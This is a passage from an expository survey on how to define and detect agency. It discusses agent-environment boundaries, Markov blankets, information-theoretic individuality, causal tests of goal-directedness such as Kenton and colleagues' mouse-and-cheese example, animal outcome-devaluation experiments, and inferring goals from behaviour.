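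Automated planners also produce new courses of action, and one was choosing a spacecraft's actions 25 years ago. Foster replies that engineers had to give such planners a complete model of the states and actions. A language-model agent has to work out for itself what a tool does and which observations matter. He sees this as a difference of degree, on a scale from fixed procedures through planners to open-ended generators.

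However, whether a system has a policy or generates one can depend on how one describes it. A language model's weights usually stay fixed during use, so one can describe it as following a single policy that takes the instruction as one of its inputs. One can equally well treat the instruction separately and say that the model produces a new policy for each goal. Foster accepts that the model is a fixed function during use. He also says that his four components are a conceptual breakdown and not a formal model, since he doesn't specify what form $\Pi$ takes or when a goal counts as satisfied. So one can't yet use his definition to determine from a mathematical description of a system whether it is an agent.

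The word "agent" is now used for almost any software built on a language model. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, cites two papers about "agents" from one AI conference. One linked several language models to make medical decisions, and the other used reinforcement learning to train systems to play games like hide and seek. Bent proposes that, at minimum, an agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and keep track of the environment's state between interactions.

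Complaints that "agent" is used too loosely are older than language models. Bent quotes Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who warned in 1995 that the word might become a "noise term". A shared standard would make test results easier to compare, but Bent deliberately leaves open what agency is and uses the word "agenticness" to avoid making claims about it. Benthall and Clark likewise call the industry's usage "watered down". They observe that splitting a job among several "agents" is often no different from dividing a program into subroutines, and needn't change the goal of any part.

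They also describe an older sense of the word, from law and economics, in which an agent is someone who acts on behalf of a principal. A model that books a flight for its user fits that sense well, because it serves the user's purpose. Barandiaran and colleagues require nearly the opposite, that an agent act according to a norm of its own.

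## Deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins

Every definition of an agent needs a boundary. To claim that a system keeps itself alive, a biologist has to specify which system. A psychologist looking for an internal model has to decide what counts as internal, and an engineer has to separate the learner from its surroundings before defining its observations and actions. But there is usually more than one reasonable place to draw the boundary in nature, and moving it can change what a system appears to be doing and how well.

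### Sticks, notebooks and heaters

Abel and colleagues use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. If she grips it firmly and feels her way across a dark room, the stick works like part of her arm, and she senses the floor through it. If she holds it loosely and runs her fingers along it, the stick is an object in her environment. The best place for the boundary depends on what she is doing. It may also depend on her skill, since Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the line between actions and observations can move as an agent's control and understanding grow.

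In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about memory. In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York and remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is as much a part of his mind as her memory is of hers. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that this confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one.

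*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) tries to sidestep the disagreement by calculating the value of an action from a combination of "features", which describe how the environment appears, and "weights", which describe what the agent values. The notebook can be placed among the features or memory among the weights, and both contribute to the result in the same way. That may be all a learner needs to choose well, but it doesn't establish whether the notebook is part of Otto, which still matters for counting agents or deciding whether stealing the notebook injures him.

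The thermostat has at least four plausible boundaries, and they lead to different verdicts when the heater burns out:

| What counts as the agent | Input | Output | After the heater burns out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Signal from the sensor | "On" or "off" | The agent works, but its environment no longer responds |
| Sensor and switch | Room temperature | "On" or "off" | The same |
| Sensor, switch and heater | Room temperature | Heat | The agent is broken |
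| All of these and the room | Weather | Heat lost through the walls | The agent can no longer regulate itself |

Organisational closure would settle the matter for a cell, but a thermostat's parts don't produce one another, so somebody has to choose.

Anna Harutyunyan raised this problem for reinforcement learning in an unpublished essay, *What is an agent?* (2020). According to Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, the essay argues that the field lacks even a basic conceptual picture of an agent. It also points out that one could plausibly draw the boundary around Bohr's person with or without the stick.

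### What changes when the boundary moves

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that moving the boundary changes several of the quantities researchers use to describe a program, even though the program runs exactly as before. Its example is a program that plays Atari games. The game produces a detailed picture, a processing step shrinks it, and a neural network estimates the value of each move. An engineer can count the shrinking step and every layer of the network as the agent, or count only the last few layers and treat everything before them as part of the environment.

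One of them is the *Bellman error*, which measures how far a program's value estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and one available action. Suppose the situations are a red lamp, after which the action earns 1, and a green lamp, after which it earns 0. The program first turns the picture grey, so it can't tell the lamps apart and always predicts a reward of 0.5.

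If the step that removes the colour belongs to the environment, the agent sees a grey lamp, and the average reward is 0.5. Its prediction is exactly right, and the Bellman error is zero. If that step belongs to the agent, the agent sees a red or green lamp, and its prediction is wrong by 0.5 every time. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the first boundary but only −0.5 under the second, although the program receives an average of 0.5 in both cases.

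The optimal policy can change too. In an example based loosely on Jiang's proof, a robot bets on a coin. Before the toss, it can weight the coin to set the chance of heads anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Its camera then photographs the coin, but a processing step shrinks the picture until heads and tails look the same.

- With the processing step in the environment, the agent can't see how the coin landed. The best policy is to weight the coin as heavily as possible and bet on heads, which wins 90 per cent of the time.
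- With the processing step in the agent, the full photograph is its input. The best policy is to bet on whichever side the photograph shows, which always wins, so there is no reason to weight the coin.

The real robot can't follow the second policy, because its processing destroys the information. It also couldn't learn much by imitating a player who does follow it, since that player may never weight the coin. Jiang warns that something similar can happen when researchers train Atari networks to imitate a planner that copies the game machine's entire memory. The copy includes the random-number generator, so the planner in effect has access to every future random outcome.

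If a definition of agency scores systems by how close they come to optimal behaviour, the same system can get different scores depending on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. For example, a robot that weights a coin and bets on heads achieves 100 per cent of the best possible result under one boundary and 90 per cent under another.

But some quantities don't depend on where the boundary is. The robot's policy wins 90 per cent of its bets in every case, and Jiang notes that the expected return of any fixed policy, measured from the start, is also unaffected. Many learning algorithms behave identically under every choice of boundary. Jiang also reformulates part of the theory so that its assumptions and guarantees no longer depend on the boundary. In the lamp example, the new guarantee is 0.5 either way.

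Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's result to support their claim that individuality depends on a *reference frame*, the set of choices an observer makes before judging agency. The result shows that a careless definition will depend on where the boundary is drawn, but it doesn't settle whether a better definition could rely only on quantities that stay the same when the boundary moves.

### Markov blankets

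A more ambitious approach is to find the boundary in the statistics of the system. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *Markov blanket* in the 1980s as a tool for reasoning about networks of variables. Let $\mu$ stand for the variables inside a candidate agent, $\eta$ for those outside it and $b$ for those in between. The variables $b$ are a Markov blanket if

$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\, p(\eta \mid b)$$

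In words, once the state of the blanket is known, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston made the boundary between a system and its environment the starting point of the free energy principle, a general theory of systems that persist. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, define a "thing" as whatever has a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates its inside from its outside. They divide the blanket into *sensory* states, which the inside doesn't directly influence, and *active* states, which the outside doesn't directly influence. In their account of a bacterium, the cell's surface is sensory and the protein filaments beneath it are active.

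The condition is very easy to meet. Even three dominoes in a row meet it. Suppose the first falls with probability 0.5, and each of the others falls with probability 0.9 if the one before it fell and 0.1 if it stayed up, because a draught can knock it over. The first and third dominoes are related. Each falls half the time, so both would fall in 25 per cent of runs if they were independent, but both fall in 41 per cent.

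Now look only at the runs in which the middle domino fell. The first fell in 90 per cent of these, the third fell in 90 per cent, and both fell in 81 per cent, which is exactly 0.9 × 0.9. The calculation works equally well when the middle domino stays up. In general, for any chain in which each variable depends only on the one before it,

$$p(x_1, x_3 \mid x_2) = \frac{p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_3 \mid x_2)}{p(x_2)} = p(x_1 \mid x_2)\,p(x_3 \mid x_2)$$

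In a row of three dominoes, the middle one is a Markov blanket between its neighbours, but nobody thinks that either neighbour is an agent. In a row of a hundred, any two dominoes with others both between and outside them form a blanket around the ones between. The row therefore contains 4,850 overlapping "things".

The formula also stays the same if $\mu$ and $\eta$ are swapped, so identifying which side is the agent requires some criterion other than the blanket. In the domino example, either the first or the third domino can be the inside. Dividing the blanket into sensory and active states doesn't help, because swapping those labels too gives another valid description. For a bacterium, the swapped description treats its actions as the sensory states of its surroundings and its sensors as their active states.

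### Are the blankets in the world or in the model?

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers have confused two ideas. A *Pearl blanket* is a feature of a statistical model that helps the model's user make inferences. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and the world. Bruineberg and colleagues consider Pearl blankets well supported but of little use for philosophical questions. They think Friston blankets could help with those questions, but only with strong further assumptions.

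Suppose the table under the dominoes sometimes shakes and topples the first and third together. The middle one is then no longer a blanket between them, because you can't tell from its state whether the table shook. If the modeller adds the shaking to the model and counts it as part of the blanket, the first and third dominoes are again independent given the blanket. A blanket in a model therefore depends partly on which variables the modeller included, and showing that it corresponds to a boundary in the world takes a further argument.

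In a reply titled *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) questions the distinction itself. Another reply, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), proposes a continuum of interpretations instead of two separate kinds. The commentary *There is no “inference within a model”* takes a more pessimistic view than Bruineberg and colleagues, arguing that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether minds extend beyond the head. Blankets would then not settle whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind.

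A second group of critics examined the mathematics. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that work on the principle had treated two different conditions as one. The first is that the inside and the outside must not directly affect each other. The second is that the independence formula must hold for the long-run probabilities of the system's states. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other.

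A doorbell illustrates half of this result. When it rings, the visitor and the person in the house both remember it for a while. They affect each other only through the bell, so the influence condition holds. A minute later the bell is silent, but if the visitor remembers a ring, the person inside probably does too. The bell's present state doesn't account for this match, so the independence formula fails. The formula can also hold when the influence condition fails, because direct influences between inside and outside can cancel exactly and leave no statistical dependence.

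Friston and colleagues concede the point. They say the principle applies only where both conditions hold, and acknowledge that early versions did not make this explicit. This answers the objection but makes the theory less general, since anyone applying it to a real organism must now check both conditions.

Biehl and colleagues also showed that a further assumption in some versions turns the system into a simple chain:

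$$\text{outside} \leftrightarrow \text{sensory} \leftrightarrow \text{active} \leftrightarrow \text{inside}$$

In a chain, the sensory states cannot directly affect the inside and the active states cannot directly affect the outside, so Biehl and colleagues doubt that the names "sensory" and "active" still fit. Friston and colleagues treat the chain as a special case, perhaps common in simple cells, where the surface lies between the filaments and the surrounding fluid. In the general case, they say, sensory states connect directly to the inside and active states connect directly to the outside.

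Living things pose another difficulty because their boundaries move and their material changes. A cell replaces the molecules of its membrane, much as a candle flame replaces its gas, so no fixed set of molecules remains its Markov blanket. Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that some interesting systems therefore have no Markov blanket, and that the free energy principle can't describe them.

*One person's modus ponens* (2022) rejects the premise. It cites results showing that, as the number of variables grows, essentially all systems have Markov blankets, provided that "soft" blankets, which are not completely sealed, count. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the objections to an earlier focus on static blankets, and offers a method for detecting boundaries that move or disappear.

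These replies make blankets more widely applicable but less useful for identifying agents. If nearly every large system has a blanket, having one doesn't distinguish a bacterium from a flame. A method that tracks moving blankets could still be useful, for example by narrowing the choice of variables for Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of semantic information, though not to a single option.

### Finding individuals in the dynamics

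Other researchers start with the complete dynamics of a small artificial world and ask which parts of it form a single unit. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looks for *entities*, patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. The idea comes from living things. For example, half a cat is far rarer than a whole one, so finding the front half makes the back half much more likely.

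A pattern here is a set of specific values at specific places and times. The Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that switch on and off, contains patterns called gliders that travel across the grid. If two gliders collide, a method that identifies patterns separately at each moment can't determine which of them, if either, a later glider continues. Biehl avoids this problem by treating a glider's whole history as a single pattern.

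To test a pattern $x$, he compares its probability with the probability it would have if its parts were independent. He does this for every way of cutting it into parts $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and keeps the lowest score:

$$\iota(x) = \min_{\text{all cuts}} \; \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots p(x_k)}$$

The pattern is an entity if $\iota(x)$ is above zero, because then even the weakest cut separates parts that support each other. With the dominoes from before, the pattern "all three fall" has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405, and there are four ways to cut it:

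| Parts | Probability if the parts were independent | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| First; second and third | 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 | 0.85 |
| First and second; third | 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 | 0.85 |
| First and third; second | 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.205 | 0.98 |
| Each separately | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 1.70 |

The lowest score is 0.85 bits, so the three falling dominoes are an entity. Each pair is also an entity, so a single run contains four overlapping entities. Biehl accepts that the measure is lenient and says that soap bubbles also qualify. He considers being an entity only one requirement for being an agent. The thesis also defines perception and action for entities but leaves goals for later work.

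The measure can also give too few individuals. Suppose the first two dominoes fall but the third stays up. The probability of this pattern is 0.045, well below the 0.225 it would have if the third were independent of the others, so the score is negative. Only the fallen pair still counts as an entity, not all three dominoes together. Similarly, the measure could exclude a leg from an animal because the leg did something improbable.

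The number of ways to cut a system into parts also grows rapidly with the number of variables. Three variables can be cut in four ways, ten in 115,974 and twenty in more than 50 trillion. Biehl's worked examples have just two variables that change over time, and he describes the calculation as infeasible for large systems without major approximations.

David Krakauer and colleagues start from persistence in *The information theory of individuality* (2020). They propose that an individual is a collection of variables that carries information from its own past into its future. Let $S_t$ be the state of a candidate individual at time $t$ and $E_t$ the state of its environment. *Mutual information*, written $I$, is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Two of their measures are

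$$I(S_t; S_{t+1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(S_t; S_{t+1} \mid E_t)$$

Krakauer and colleagues describe three kinds of individuality. They measure the first, which they associate with organisms, by how well a system's present state predicts its future. They measure the second, which they associate with colonies, by how much the system's present state adds to that prediction once the environment's state is known. In the third, the environment drives most of what the system does next. None of the three requires a membrane, so an ant colony or a cultural group can qualify, and a system can have each kind to a greater or lesser degree.

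A weathervane shows why one might want both measures. Suppose the wind blows all day from one of four directions, each equally likely, and the vane follows it. The vane's present direction predicts its next one perfectly, so the first measure is 2 bits. But the vane keeps its direction only because the wind does, so knowing the vane's present direction doesn't improve the prediction for anyone who already knows the wind's, and the second measure is zero.

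A pebble lying in one of four boxes is harder to exclude. It stays in its box whatever the wind does, so it scores 2 bits on both measures even though it does nothing to stay there. Perfect regulation produces the opposite error. Regulating temperature is one of the most impressive things an animal does, but if an animal always held its temperature at exactly 37 degrees, there would be no uncertainty about its temperature to reduce, and that variable would contribute zero bits.

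A researcher who wants to find individuals, rather than score one already proposed, has to compare different ways of dividing the variables between $S$ and $E$. Adding variables to $S$ never lowers the first measure, so the whole world always scores at least as high as any organism in it. The search therefore also needs a rule about the size of $S$, and different rules will produce different individuals.

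For a language model working with tools, the first measure would put the boundary in an unfamiliar place, around each conversation rather than around the network. The network's weights are the same in every run, so they add nothing to the score. The text of a conversation differs between runs and carries over from each step to the next, so it supplies most of the information. A thousand conversations running on the same weights would therefore be a thousand candidate individuals.

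## Testing whether a system acts because of what its actions bring about

Even a pebble has a boundary, so having one doesn't show that a system acts for a purpose. A further test is whether the system behaves as it does *because of* the results. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size, and water would run past it. By contrast, a firm that has found the most profitable price for its product would probably choose another if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

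Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. To find out that the rock fails this test, somebody has to change the pipe or work out what would happen if they did, because watching the rock block the pipe isn't enough, however long they watch.

### Moving the cheese

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right can succeed by landing on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is there:

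$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

An ordinary causal graph of this situation has three variables: the mouse's choice $D$, its position $X$, and $U$, which records whether the mouse gets the cheese. The arrows run $D \to X \to U$. Kenton and colleagues call these *object-level* variables and pair each with a *mechanism* variable, which sets how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for $X$ is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for $U$ is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for $D$ is the mouse's policy.

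An experimenter can intervene on either kind. Lifting the mouse onto the left square in a single trial changes its position but not the ice, and the mouse can't prepare for it. Changing the ice affects every trial, so the mouse has a chance to learn, and the experimenter looks at what it does once its behaviour has settled.

| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
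|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% |

To find the arrows, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, changes one variable and checks whether another responds. An informed mouse goes right in the first case but left in the second and third, so arrows run from the cheese mechanism and the ice mechanism to the policy. In the last row, moving some of the cheese does not change the best choice, so an experimenter who tried only that change would miss the arrow from the cheese mechanism.

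These arrows run against the order of events. The mouse chooses before it slips or eats, but its rule for choosing depends on what determines those outcomes. For the rock, no arrow runs from the pipe's width to the rock's size.

### Separating goals from means

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, though it presumably cares only about the cheese. To tell which responses reflect what it cares about, Kenton and colleagues cut a variable off from its effects and check whether the policy still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism. Suppose a keeper hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that knows this has no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is.

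A second check excludes responses that don't depend on what the actions bring about. If the mouse's choice made no difference to where it ended up, moving the cheese should no longer affect its policy. A mouse that still turned towards the new location would be reacting to the cheese without acting to get it.

An arrow that passes both checks is called *terminal*. If a terminal arrow runs from one variable's mechanism to another's, the first variable is a goal and the second is a decision. Kenton and colleagues assign decisions and goals to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

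They prove that this procedure recovers exactly the right decisions and goals under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent maximises expected utility after every intervention. So the theorem shows that the experiments will find ideal agents in a system that contains them. With weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions, but it may also mislabel other things as decisions. But experiments of this kind can still work when choices are imperfect. In simulations, Richens and Everitt let decision-makers choose at random whenever the loss from taking the worse option was small enough, and still recovered the causal structure with high accuracy.

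The procedure fails in a different way when agents share a goal. If a person and a robot assistant work towards the same utility, the procedure merges them into one agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is wrong.

The method can also expose influence that a designer meant to prevent. One proposal for making content recommenders safer was to reward them for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase the reward. But engineers usually build such models from past clicks. If people started to react differently to recommended content, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. Under the causal test, the system is therefore influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

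### A thermostat with and without its designers

Suppose somebody replaces a thermostat's heater with a unit that cools the room. When the temperature drops to 19 degrees, the thermostat turns the unit on, the room gets colder, and the unit stays on. The thermostat never adapts, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as one.

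For most reinforcement-learning systems, this test counts the training process as an agent but generally not the trained network. If the rules of a game changed so that the loser won, a frozen game-playing network would keep trying to win under the old rules. Training would adapt to the change and produce a network that tries to get beaten. But Butlin counts the trained network itself as an agent because of how it learned its moves.

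The test classifies the bacterium the same way as the thermostat. Adler's mutant *E. coli* swam towards galactose although they couldn't metabolise it, so their swimming didn't depend on whether it fed them. Natural selection might change how the bacteria steer over many generations. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, applies this reasoning to human reflexes in the comments on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), the forum post that announced the paper. He writes that evolution under other conditions would have given people other spinal reflexes, and that a reflex therefore gets its agency from evolution. He contrasts such cases with "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

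Kenton and colleagues regard it as an insight that simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Counting the creator's contribution also makes the definition very broad. A chair would have a different shape if people sat differently, so the chair and its carpenter pass the test as a single system, although only the carpenter adapts. Fixing a timescale would help. In a follow-up, *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, suggest testing for adaptation at several timescales. A person who feels cold puts on a coat within minutes, while a species may evolve warmer fur over thousands of years. If the test covers only minutes, the person still passes but the thermostat does not.

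### Language models that adapt during a conversation

A language model can often adjust when it is told in its instructions that an action has a new effect, even though its weights are fixed like those of the frozen game-playing network. Suppose an office assistant built on such a model has one command that archives a file and another that deletes it. If an administrator swaps what the commands do and mentions this in the instructions, a competent model will use the "delete" command to archive. MacDermott and colleagues put language models at the highest of the four levels that Dennett distinguishes, which are, from lowest to highest: adapting by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others.

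The objection that the model still follows one fixed policy, with the notice as part of its input, would apply equally to a person, since one could write everything she will ever learn into a single fixed rule from life histories to actions. Kenton and colleagues measure the mouse's policy after the mouse has had a chance to learn from earlier trials. For a language model working on a long task, the earlier trials are in its input text. If each command counts as a trial, the model passes the test for any change it can read about or detect.

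To test whether a model notices the effects of its actions or only relies on what it reads, an experimenter could swap the two commands without telling it and see whether it changes its behavior once the wrong files start to disappear. If it does, it is responding to what its actions bring about as well as to what people tell it.

Passing the causal test in one conversation is still weak evidence of a stable goal. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that people wrongly presume language-model agents can sustain coherent goals, even though these agents inherit the hallucinations and unpredictability of their underlying models. An experimenter can partly address this worry by repeating the test across many conversations and checking whether the model adapts to bring about the same outcome each time.

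### Spoiled rewards and free rewards

Psychologists who study animal learning had been running experiments like this for decades. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Adams and Dickinson then injected some of the rats with lithium chloride after they ate the pellets, which made them ill. Other rats got the same injections at times unconnected with the pellets. When the rats were returned to the lever, those that associated the pellets with illness pressed it less than the others did.

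Pressing the lever had to produce nothing in that final test, because a rat that received a nauseating pellet after each press could learn from scratch to stop. Without pellets, the rat could stop only by combining two things it had already learned, that pressing brought pellets and that pellets were now bad.

The companion test, *contingency degradation*, breaks the link between action and outcome without making the outcome less valuable. The experimenter starts giving the animal the same reward whether or not it acts. Animals then perform the action less, according to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. The two tests correspond to Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson's two conditions for goal-directed action, which *GOALIATH* describes as a belief criterion and a desire criterion. The animal must show that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome and that it wants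 the outcome.

In the mouse example, free rewards correspond to ice so slippery that the mouse's choice makes no difference, and spoiling the reward corresponds to changing what the mouse gains by reaching the cheese. But the 1981 test is stricter than the causal definition, because it allows no relearning. The Q-learning program from the sawmill would fail it, because the program stores a single number for each action, and spoiling the reward elsewhere doesn't change that number until the program tries the action again. Kenton and colleagues allow time to learn, so the program would pass their test as long as its training continued.

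Balleine and colleagues' own experiment shows how much such results depend on the details. They taught 16 thirsty rats to earn water by performing two actions in order, with half pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and half doing the reverse. In one later session, the rats earned a sucrose solution instead. Eight rats received lithium chloride straight afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. Both groups had worked for the sucrose at similar rates, performing each action about six or seven times a minute.

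The next day, with no reward available, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others did. The groups didn't differ on the first action. In another experiment, all the rats were injected straight away, and half then tasted the sucrose again before the test. Tasting it again reduced the first action but didn't affect the second.

The action furthest from the reward changed only after the rats had tasted the sucrose and found that it was now unpleasant. Balleine and colleagues think the action closest to the reward depends partly on a Pavlovian process, in which signals of a reward attract or repel the animal regardless of what its actions achieve. If they are right, the action closest to the reward isn't necessarily the more goal-directed of the two, even though it changed at once.

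### Habits

Long practice can make an action fail the devaluation test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports that after moderate training, rats press a lever less when its reward has been spoiled, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Researchers call this persistent pressing a habit and hold that the surroundings trigger it regardless of its outcome.

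More training does not always make behavior insensitive to devaluation. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017) compared rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training and found that only the 8-day group responded to devaluation. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, even after at least 100 sessions, the animals pressed less for alcohol if they had just had access to it. Nor has anyone found a reliable way to produce this insensitivity in people through extra training. De Wit and colleagues tried five times and failed. In one attempt, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, with either 6 or 99 practice trials. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. The extra practice didn't make the students any more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

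A rat that has formed a habit is hardly less of an agent than it was before. It would presumably stop pressing the lever if each press brought a sickening pellet, which is all that Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. The devaluation test therefore seems better suited to classifying actions than animals.

Even tests of a single action can give mixed results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* cites rats with brain damage that no longer changed their behavior when rewards were free, but still did when rewards were spoiled. The ideal agent in Kenton and colleagues' theorem would respond to both changes, so these rats fit neither of the theory's categories.

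### Choosing the variables

The conclusion can also depend on what the experimenter measures. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice with long training kept pressing a lever after the reward lost its value, but they licked less and checked for the reward less often. A researcher who recorded only lever presses would conclude that the mice no longer acted for the reward, while one who recorded only licks would conclude that they still did.

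Kenton and colleagues demonstrate a similar problem in their own method. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a workshop builds it, and its readings are correct or not. Their procedure labels these variables differently depending on which ones the model includes:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
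| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

None of these descriptions is unreasonable, and they all show that somebody designed the thermometer for a purpose. The problem is more serious if the choice of variables can make agency appear or disappear. In the forum discussion, zac_kenton expected that a coarser choice of variables might change the number of agents but not whether agency was present, though he had no results to prove it. The paper acknowledges that the level of detail may affect whether the method discovers any agents. This is one instance of the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues see in every part of the concept of agency.

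Ryan Carey, who has worked with Everitt on causal models of incentives, raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. To apply the method to a physical system, someone must first decide which parts are object-level variables and which are mechanisms. Carey doubts there is an objectively right answer to whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, or whether some state inside an ant represents how fighting affects its queen. He concludes that the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents. *discovering agents*, a critical commentary with the same title as the paper, adds that a mechanism nobody can intervene on is just a product of the modeller's imagination.

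Everitt answers that the division comes from repetition. Someone playing a slot machine chooses an arm, sees the payout and chooses again. Her second choice depends on the first payout, which depends on how the machine works. If the graph leaves out the first round, an arrow runs directly from the machine's mechanism to her policy. This works well for systems that an experimenter can run many times, such as software and laboratory rats. It works much less well for reflexes and ants, because nobody can rerun their evolution with different consequences, so the verdict rests on a thought experiment.

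### Telling the system about the change

Both the mouse and the firm adapt only if they know what has changed. A system that fails to respond may be indifferent to the effects of its actions, or it may not have found out about them. Judging by the first action, Balleine and colleagues' rats looked indifferent to the sucrose until they tasted it. Some of the group's earlier rats also needed a second taste before they pressed a lever less, but the psychologist Robert Rescorla's rats pressed less without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suggest that a small difference in equipment may explain this. Their rats had to push a panel to reach the food after pressing the lever, so the lever press was one step further from the reward than in Rescorla's cages.

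It isn't clear what it would mean to tell a machine that its actions now have different effects. Swapping two wires in the thermostat could count as informing it that the heater now cools, or as building a different thermostat. Retraining a network could likewise count as informing it or as building a different network. If every alteration counts as informing, the rock blocking the pipe also passes the test, because a plumber who knew the pipe was wider could bring a bigger rock.

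One remedy would be to let a system learn of the change only through its normal inputs. The rat then passes by tasting and the language model by reading. An ordinary thermostat fails because no temperature reading can change its rule. But a slightly more complex thermostat could compare the temperature before and after it switches the unit on, and reverse its rule if the room gets colder. It would count as an agent without its designers' help, although a cold room would still do it no harm.

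## Inferring goals from behaviour

Causal tests require changing what a system's actions bring about. Often observers cannot do this and have only a record of what the system did. They then infer a goal by assuming that the system acts sensibly and asking what it would have to want. But every behaviour fits some goal, so finding one that fits is not evidence of agency. Several research groups therefore measure how much better a goal predicts the behaviour than some alternative does. Their measures give sensible results on small examples, but the results depend on which goals and alternatives the observer considers.

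### The intentional stance

Dennett described three strategies for predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* is to use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, which is the best way to predict how a stone will fall. The *design stance* is to assume that the thing works as its maker intended, which is how people know, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. The *intentional stance* is to treat the thing as a rational agent and predict what it will do from what it believes and wants. A human playing against a chess computer can't simulate its circuits, but can assume that the machine wants to win and will take an undefended queen.

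Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably in many situations, because having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way. He regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can support this stance.

In a 1981 essay, Dennett considered the objection that the intentional stance could be applied even to the lectern in a lecture hall, by describing it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The description fits everything the lectern does. Dennett answered that it gives us no predictive power we didn't already have, since everyone knew the lectern would stay put. A formal version of the stance therefore has to define what counts as a gain in prediction.

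### Some goal fits any behaviour

A reward that is always zero makes every policy optimal, and so does any other constant reward. If every step earns $c$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, the return of any policy is

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

The actions don't appear in this sum, so all policies do equally well. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to inferring rewards from behaviour, calls such reward functions "just silly".

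A reward function can be constructed under which a system's observed behaviour earns more than any alternative. Give the system a reward of 1 whenever it does what it in fact does in that state, and 0 otherwise. Its own policy then earns a discounted return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and any policy that ever departs from it earns less. Requiring the observed behaviour to outperform its alternatives therefore excludes reward functions that make all behaviours equally good, but it still allows a lectern to count as pursuing the goal of standing still.

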